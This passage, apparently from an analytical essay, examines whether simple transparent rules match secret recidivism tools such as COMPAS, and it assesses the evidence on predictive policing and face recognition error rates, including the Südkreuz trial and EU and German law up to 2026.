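| Lay people, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Model with two features | 66.8% |
| Model with seven features | 66.6% |
| More complex machine-learning model, seven features | 65.2% |

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, found a rule for the same county that needs no arithmetic at all:

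1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

CORELS, the computer program that found this list, searches for the list with the fewest errors, with a penalty for longer lists. It discards groups of lists as soon as it can prove that none of them will beat the best one so far. When the search ends, it can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the data it learned from. On cases held back for testing, its lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS.

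Anyone can see that this rule is questionable, because it flags a 19-year-old man with no record and clears a 19-year-old woman with two prior offences. Rudin and colleagues value the rule because people can criticise it, which is impossible with a secret formula, but they do not recommend using it.

The SVRV cited Dressel for its statement that simple rules had shown *higher* predictive power than COMPAS, but the evidence does not support that. The two-feature model was 1.4 percentage points more accurate, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (64.3 to 69.2) contains the whole interval for COMPAS (64.3 to 66.5). Dressel and Farid called their model "nearly equivalent", and Angelino and colleagues called theirs "approximately as accurate". Lay people did slightly worse than COMPAS. Simple rules therefore predicted as well as COMPAS, which is still a problem for a company that sells a secret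 algorithm.

It is also doubtful that COMPAS is a complex algorithm. According to Mölders, Equivant states that its pretrial risk score uses only six features, and Rudin and colleagues write that the violence score uses no more than 26. Much of the questionnaire is for assessing what help or supervision a person needs. Equivant has also described the calculation as logistic regression with a few transformed features. The contrast between 2 features and 137 is therefore misleading, and COMPAS is a black box mainly because Equivant keeps it secret.

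This makes COMPAS a poor test of the stable-world principle, which is about complexity. The more complex machine-learning model in the table is a better test, and it predicted no more accurately than two features alone. Angelino and colleagues likewise found that their short rule lists matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Both results support Gigerenzer, though they come largely from one county.

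A comparison of COMPAS with another tool in actual use, the Public Safety Assessment, is less favourable to transparency. The assessment, which a charitable foundation developed for bail decisions, adds up points for nine published factors. Moore reports that COMPAS ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender 69 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 66 per cent for the assessment, and asks whether transparency explains the difference. It may not, because the figures come from different defendants and the assessment deliberately ignores sex, education and employment.

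### When algorithms beat people

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for their lay participants. The descriptions were limited to a few useful facts, almost half of the defendants reoffended, and participants got immediate feedback. Judges, by contrast, read long, messy files and may never find out what became of the people they released.

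The team repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases. Under the original conditions, people were right in 64 per cent of cases and COMPAS in 65 per cent, nearly the same as in the original experiment. The researchers then asked participants to predict rearrest for violent crime, which occurred for only 11 per cent of the defendants. COMPAS was right in 89 per cent of cases, people with feedback in 83 per cent and people without it in 60 per cent. Participants still overestimated the danger even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

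Someone who predicted that nobody would commit a violent crime would also reach 89 per cent. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and algorithms ranked offenders by risk. In one set of probation cases, participants read about ten further risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The half of the offenders they considered most dangerous contained 58 per cent of those who went back to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74 per cent for an established risk tool, the LSI-R, and 80 per cent for the researchers' own statistical model.

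These results count against unaided judgement, which Gigerenzer does not defend here. He recommends explicit rules, and the LSI-R is itself a kind of checklist. But the results also qualify the case for very short rules, because the extra factors improved the model's ranking of people by risk, even though they hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. Dressel and Farid's headline comparison and the one by Angelino and colleagues both count correct yes-or-no predictions, so they could have missed such a benefit. A ranking matters when, for example, a probation service can supervise only some of the people on its list.

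### Transparency first?

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that researchers had spent too much effort on definitions of fairness and should insist on transparency first. One of their examples was a prisoner, Mr Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a wrongly calculated COMPAS score. They also reported that Broward County used the score meant for parole to decide whom to release before trial.

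Northpointe's representatives answered that every agency using the tools already has full access to the features and the scoring process. The German credit agencies made a similar claim about their supervisors' access. Rudin and colleagues replied that "agency" does not include the person being scored, who has the strongest reason to look for a mistake. They also welcomed signs that Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent. A patent would protect the business without secrecy, which would weaken the trade-secret objection to full disclosure.

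*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the article by Rudin and colleagues, accepts that transparency is fundamental but denies that a simple public formula is enough, because algorithms only inform decisions about defendants. Judges also weigh other considerations, and no equation describes how they combine these with the risk of reoffending. The criminologist Shawn Bushway added that scores based on criminal history leave out things that can change, such as taking part in a programme for released prisoners. Rudin and colleagues agree that judges should consider these, and say that a transparent score makes it easier to do so.

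They are convincing about individual mistakes like the one in the parole case, which no definition of fairness between groups would have revealed, but less convincing about putting transparency ahead of fairness between groups. A court can publish both its formula and its error rates by race, and the two-feature model shows that publishing the formula does not remove racial differences in those rates.

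How much the scores influence judges is still uncertain. *Algorithmic fairness*, published in August 2025, says that judges and parole boards have relied on them increasingly over the past decade, and that people with high scores lose the chance of a lighter sentence or early release. But Mölders cites fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found that some judges' offices put the printed score sheet near the end of a file of a hundred pages or more. Publishing the formula would do little for a defendant if nobody knew how much the judge relied on the score.

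Recent work on the Broward data has identified another choice built into COMPAS, whose predictions lean towards jail. Correcting this makes the predictions more accurate overall and reduces the disadvantage for black and young defendants, but it slightly increases the risk that someone released before trial commits a crime. Legislators and courts should decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, but they cannot do so while the trade-off is hidden in a company's software.

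### How many errors people accept

In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (2021), Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner studied what the public expects of such tools. Interviewers questioned 3,086 people from a representative sample of German households. Everyone answered questions about Schufa. Half then answered questions about algorithms that predict reoffending, judge job applicants or assess healthy behaviour, and the other half about human experts doing the same. For reoffending, respondents imagined 100 offenders who were at risk and said how many COMPAS would miss and how many misses they would accept. They then did the same for false alarms among 100 offenders who were not at risk.

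Across the four fields, people expected about 20 to 30 errors per 100 cases and were willing to accept only 5 to 7. Rebitschek and colleagues also compared the estimates with the tools' measured accuracy. For COMPAS, 61 per cent of respondents overestimated the accuracy and 25 per cent underestimated it. For Schufa, 45.5 per cent overestimated it and 33 per cent underestimated it, and the average estimate was almost exactly right. The claim that most people underestimate the errors therefore holds for COMPAS but not quite for credit scores.

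The authors also calculated that about 91 per cent of the people flagged would have to reoffend for the prediction to satisfy the average respondent, compared with roughly 60 per cent who did in Broward County. No tool discussed here comes close to 91 per cent, and respondents were about as strict with human experts. Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions, which described offenders as "at risk", a term that can include people who never reoffend. Even so, the gap is large, and listing a tool's weights would not reduce it.

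## Predictive policing and face recognition

COMPAS scores people whom the police have already arrested. Police forces also use algorithms earlier, to decide where to patrol and whom to watch. Some of this software forecasts where crime will occur and marks streets or small squares on a map. Other programs list people who seem likely to commit a crime or become the victim of one. Leese (2025), in *Algorithm*, explains that the maps often rely on "near repeats", the tendency of burglars to strike again soon and close by. The lists use facts about individuals, such as previous convictions and contacts with criminal networks. Face recognition compares a face on camera with stored photos and estimates whether they show the same person, rather than making a forecast.

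Gigerenzer has said very little about predictive policing. The SVRV's 2018 report mentions the topic only to exclude it. In the interview with Behavioral Scientist, Gigerenzer said that "it doesn't work very well" and that it would be better to train experts. He gave no figures and did not distinguish between systems that map where crime is likely and systems that list people likely to be involved in it.

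He has said more about face recognition, partly in "Unstatistik", a monthly column on misleading statistics that he founded in 2012 with the economist Thomas Bauer and the statistician Walter Krämer. His argument there is about false alarms, and the trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station produced the numbers to test it.

### Feedback in crime records

Software trained on police records learns partly where the police have patrolled. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing, but past patrols have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. The police have ten patrols, each of which records five offences a month in either district. If they follow the records and send six patrols to the first district and four to the second, they record another 30 and 20 offences. The ratio stays at 60 to 40, so the forecast seems accurate every month. If they send all ten patrols to the first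 district, its share of the records rises to 73 per cent after one month (110 of 150) and 80 per cent after two (160 of 200).

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) simulated how this could happen in Oakland, California. They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, an American program that forecasts where crimes will occur, on the city's recorded drug offences. It would have directed police towards black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs about equally. The loop is weaker for burglary, because victims report break-ins whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas police discover most drug offences themselves.

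Risk scores can create a similar feedback loop in court. Lischka and Klingel (2017), in *When Machines Judge People*, point out that a high risk score may lead to a longer prison sentence, which may make reoffending more likely.

As with COMPAS, publishing features and weights does nothing about flaws in the data. Dividing the number of new offences by the number of patrols would reveal the flaw here, since 30/6 and 20/4 both equal 5. This requires the police to record where they patrolled as well as what they found.

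### Forecasting places

PRECOBS, a German program, applies the near-repeat idea to burglary. When a new break-in looks like the work of a professional, the program proposes an alert for the surrounding area, and a police operator decides whether to issue it. Baden-Württemberg tested it in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe for six months from October 2015. Dominik Gerstner of the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law compared burglary figures and surveyed officers. He concluded that any reduction was probably moderate and that he could not firmly attribute it to the software. If police patrol an area and no burglary follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol worked. Baden-Württemberg gave up the program in 2019, and secrecy had little to do with the decision because the basic rule was well known.

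The Markup, an American investigative newsroom, partly avoided this difficulty in 2023. Its journalists checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. All were for places the police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or less than half a per cent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. A police captain said the department had hardly used the software, if at all.

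That figure is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, because most small squares see no crime during any one shift. It also measures the software's precision (the share of marked squares where crime occurs), not its hit rate (the share of crime that falls inside marked squares). In an early trial in the English county of Kent, 8.5 per cent of street crime fell inside the marked squares, compared with 5 per cent inside the areas police analysts had chosen, according to The Living Library's *Predictive policing*. The software can therefore do better than analysts even when almost all the squares it marks see no crime.

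The best evidence for such maps comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. Patrols received the algorithm's map on some days and an analyst's on others. Time spent in the algorithm's squares was associated with an average 7.4 per cent reduction in crime, while the analysts' map had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

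Gigerenzer's remark fits Plainfield but is too sweeping for Los Angeles. PredPol is also a poor example of a black box. It adapted a method for forecasting earthquakes, on the reasoning that repeat events are easier to predict than first ones, as La Vie des idées (2016) explains. The program uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. In Plainfield, the predictions were weak and the police ignored them, and disclosure would not have solved either problem.

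### Listing people

In 2013 the Chicago police used an algorithm to draw up a list of 426 people at especially high risk of being involved in a shooting. The algorithm relied mainly on whether police had previously arrested them with someone who was later killed. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and examined the city's homicide trend.

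The list was meant for prevention, but it did not make the people on it any less likely to be shot or killed, and it did not improve the trend. People on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that some had used them to look for suspects.

Only three of the 405 people killed in the following year were on the list. About 0.7 per cent of the 426 people listed were killed, compared with about 0.015 per cent of Chicago's 2.7 million inhabitants. The people the algorithm listed were therefore at nearly 50 times the average risk, although an estimate based on three deaths is very uncertain. But the list missed more than 99 per cent of the victims, and over 99 per cent of the people on it survived the year.

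Secrecy was also a fault in Chicago, where the police long refused to say what went into the scores. In 2017 the city published a later version of the data without names, and journalists writing for the *New York Times* estimated the weights. They found that age counted most and gang membership hardly mattered, contrary to how the police had described the program. The disclosure corrected that impression, but officers could not learn from it how to help someone at risk. The city shut the program down in 2019.

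### The false-alarm calculation at Südkreuz

From August 2017 to July 2018, the German federal police tested three face recognition systems at Südkreuz station. Volunteers, 312 in the first half, played wanted people and carried transponders so that the police could tell when one had walked past. According to DW, the interior ministry reported that the system found 80 per cent of the volunteers and wrongly flagged one person in 1,000. The minister, Horst Seehofer, said the system was ready for broad use.

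In his lecture slides *Sind wir risikokompetent?*, Gigerenzer uses the same two rates to illustrate "collective number blindness". He quotes a member of the European Parliament who took an error rate of 0.1 per cent to mean 99.9 per cent hits. The politician confused the share of innocent people the system correctly ignores with the share of wanted people it finds.

How many innocent people the system flags for each wanted person it finds depends on how many of each walk past:

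(false positive rate × innocent passers-by) / (hit rate × wanted passers-by)

The passenger numbers come from a government answer to parliament, *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018). About 106,000 people used the station each day, and the trial cameras filmed about 26,000 of them. Nobody knows how many wanted people pass through, so the table covers two cases, one a day and one a week.

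| Setting | Hit rate | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Innocent people flagged per wanted person found, if one passes each day | The same, if one passes each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's headline figures | 80% | 0.1% | 26 | 33 | 230 |
| Any of the three systems can raise an alarm | 80% | 0.34% | 88 | 110 | 770 |
| The systems must agree | 67% | 0.00018% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

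If cameras covered everyone in the station, the headline rate would produce 106 false alarms a day. The police counted 6,760 false alarms among about 2,010,000 people in the second half of the trial, which matches the second row. That averages about 0.11 per cent for each of the three systems, which probably explains the ministry's "one in 1,000".

Gigerenzer's argument is strong against the first two settings but has little force against the third, which produces few false alarms but, as a trade-off, misses a third of the wanted people. The third setting's figures are also the least certain, since 0.00018 per cent of two million people is only about four false alarms. The second half of the trial was fairly easy for the system, because the stored photos came from the station's own cameras.

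The police replied that the system only raises an alarm and that an officer checks every one. An officer who sees that two photos show different people can drop the matter at once. But the government conceded that the trial had not tested how well officers make these checks. It also defended the technology by arguing that people's attention to a video screen declines after 20 minutes. If there are many alarms, that is a reason to doubt the officers' checks too.

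Even the federal police could not inspect the algorithms, because the manufacturers treated them as trade secrets. A list of features and weights would have helped little, since face recognition normally uses neural networks. The published error rates were far more useful, because the calculation requires them. Members of parliament asked about errors for people with darker skin, but the government gave no figures.

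### Error rates today

Face recognition has improved a lot since then. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system used by London's Metropolitan Police. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system found 89 per cent of the people it was meant to find and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. With 1,000 people on the list, it wrongly flagged about one in 60,000. In the year to September 2025 the force scanned more than three million faces in live use and counted ten false alerts and about 2,000 correct ones. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black.

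A face recognition search can produce few false alarms and still find no one. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, a false positive rate of about 0.0003 per cent, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Either no wanted person walked past or the cameras missed them, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

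heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, which draws on Gigerenzer and the political scientist Vera Wilde, warns that even an error rate of 0.001 per cent can do devastating damage. At Südkreuz that rate would mean one false alarm every four days. For software that scans a billion private messages a day for images of child abuse, it would mean 10,000 a day. Wilde adds that mass screening is most harmful when checking a result is costly or impossible. An identity check can usually settle whether a face matches, whereas no check can settle whether someone on Chicago's list would have fired a gun.

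German police mostly search for faces after a crime, using a system at the Federal Criminal Police Office. Criminal investigation departments made 313,500 searches in 2025, up from 121,000 the year before, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026), which also reports a bias against asylum seekers. *New police technology in Germany* (2024) describes an upgrade with an error rate "close to zero", after which 50 photo experts would no longer be needed. That would remove the human check the police relied on when defending Südkreuz. An error rate "close to zero" is also hard to interpret without the size of the database. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of five million faces would produce five wrong candidates.

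### What the police may keep secret

Police have a better case for keeping their algorithms secret than credit agencies do. A burglar who could see the map of predicted crime locations would choose another street, and a fugitive who knew which cameras used face recognition could avoid them. Gigerenzer's reply to the concern that people will game transparent algorithms is that they may improve their behaviour, but this does not apply to someone who commits the same crime elsewhere. He and his colleagues exempt fraud detection from their demand for transparency for a similar reason.

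This argument applies to the current map, the watchlist and the position of cameras, but it is much weaker for features, weights and error rates. A burglar gains almost nothing from learning that recent burglaries raise the forecast for nearby houses. Publishing old maps is also harmless, and The Markup needed only expired predictions to test the software in Plainfield. Lists of people are harder to disclose, because telling a suspect about an investigation can ruin it. A court or an independent authority could check these entries without making them public, provided it has the expertise the German data protection authorities lacked on credit scores.

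### The law in 2026

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a list like Chicago's, which drew on arrest records.

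The Act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for kidnap victims, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state needs its own law to use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse large amounts of data automatically. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir, which links separate police databases and searches them for connections. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they set too low a threshold for using such analysis. Linking data can reveal new things about people, including those who have done nothing wrong, so police need a stronger reason as they combine more data or use more powerful methods.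 The judges also warned that self-learning systems could become so hard to trace that the state could no longer supervise them.

The ruling limits when police may use such software but largely lets the manufacturer keep its secrets. Hesse amended its law and kept the program. Bavaria introduced another Palantir system in 2024, after the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examined the source code and found no back doors. This security check could not show whether the software singles out the right people. The Society for Civil Rights, a German non-profit, challenged the Bavarian law before the Constitutional Court in 2025. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir before its parliament had passed a law allowing police to use the software.

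The court had not ruled directly on face recognition when *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector* appeared, so the study looks to the court's 2018 decision on automatic number-plate readers for guidance. The judges held that a scan interferes with the rights of every driver it checks, even if it finds nothing. By that reasoning, face recognition at Südkreuz interferes with the rights of all 26,000 people filmed there each day, however low the false alarm rate is.

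The government dropped a plan for face recognition at 135 stations and 14 airports. Eurozine's *The end of anonymity* attributes this to the outcry over Clearview AI, a company that had collected photos of faces from the internet. The dispute resumed in 2024, when Bavaria's interior minister called for live face recognition at stations. The state's data protection commissioner objected that its errors could lead to hundreds of wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Bavarian interior minister wants live facial recognition at German train stations*. *Staat scannt Verhalten* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the federal cabinet backed further digital powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police, with plans that include AI video surveillance.
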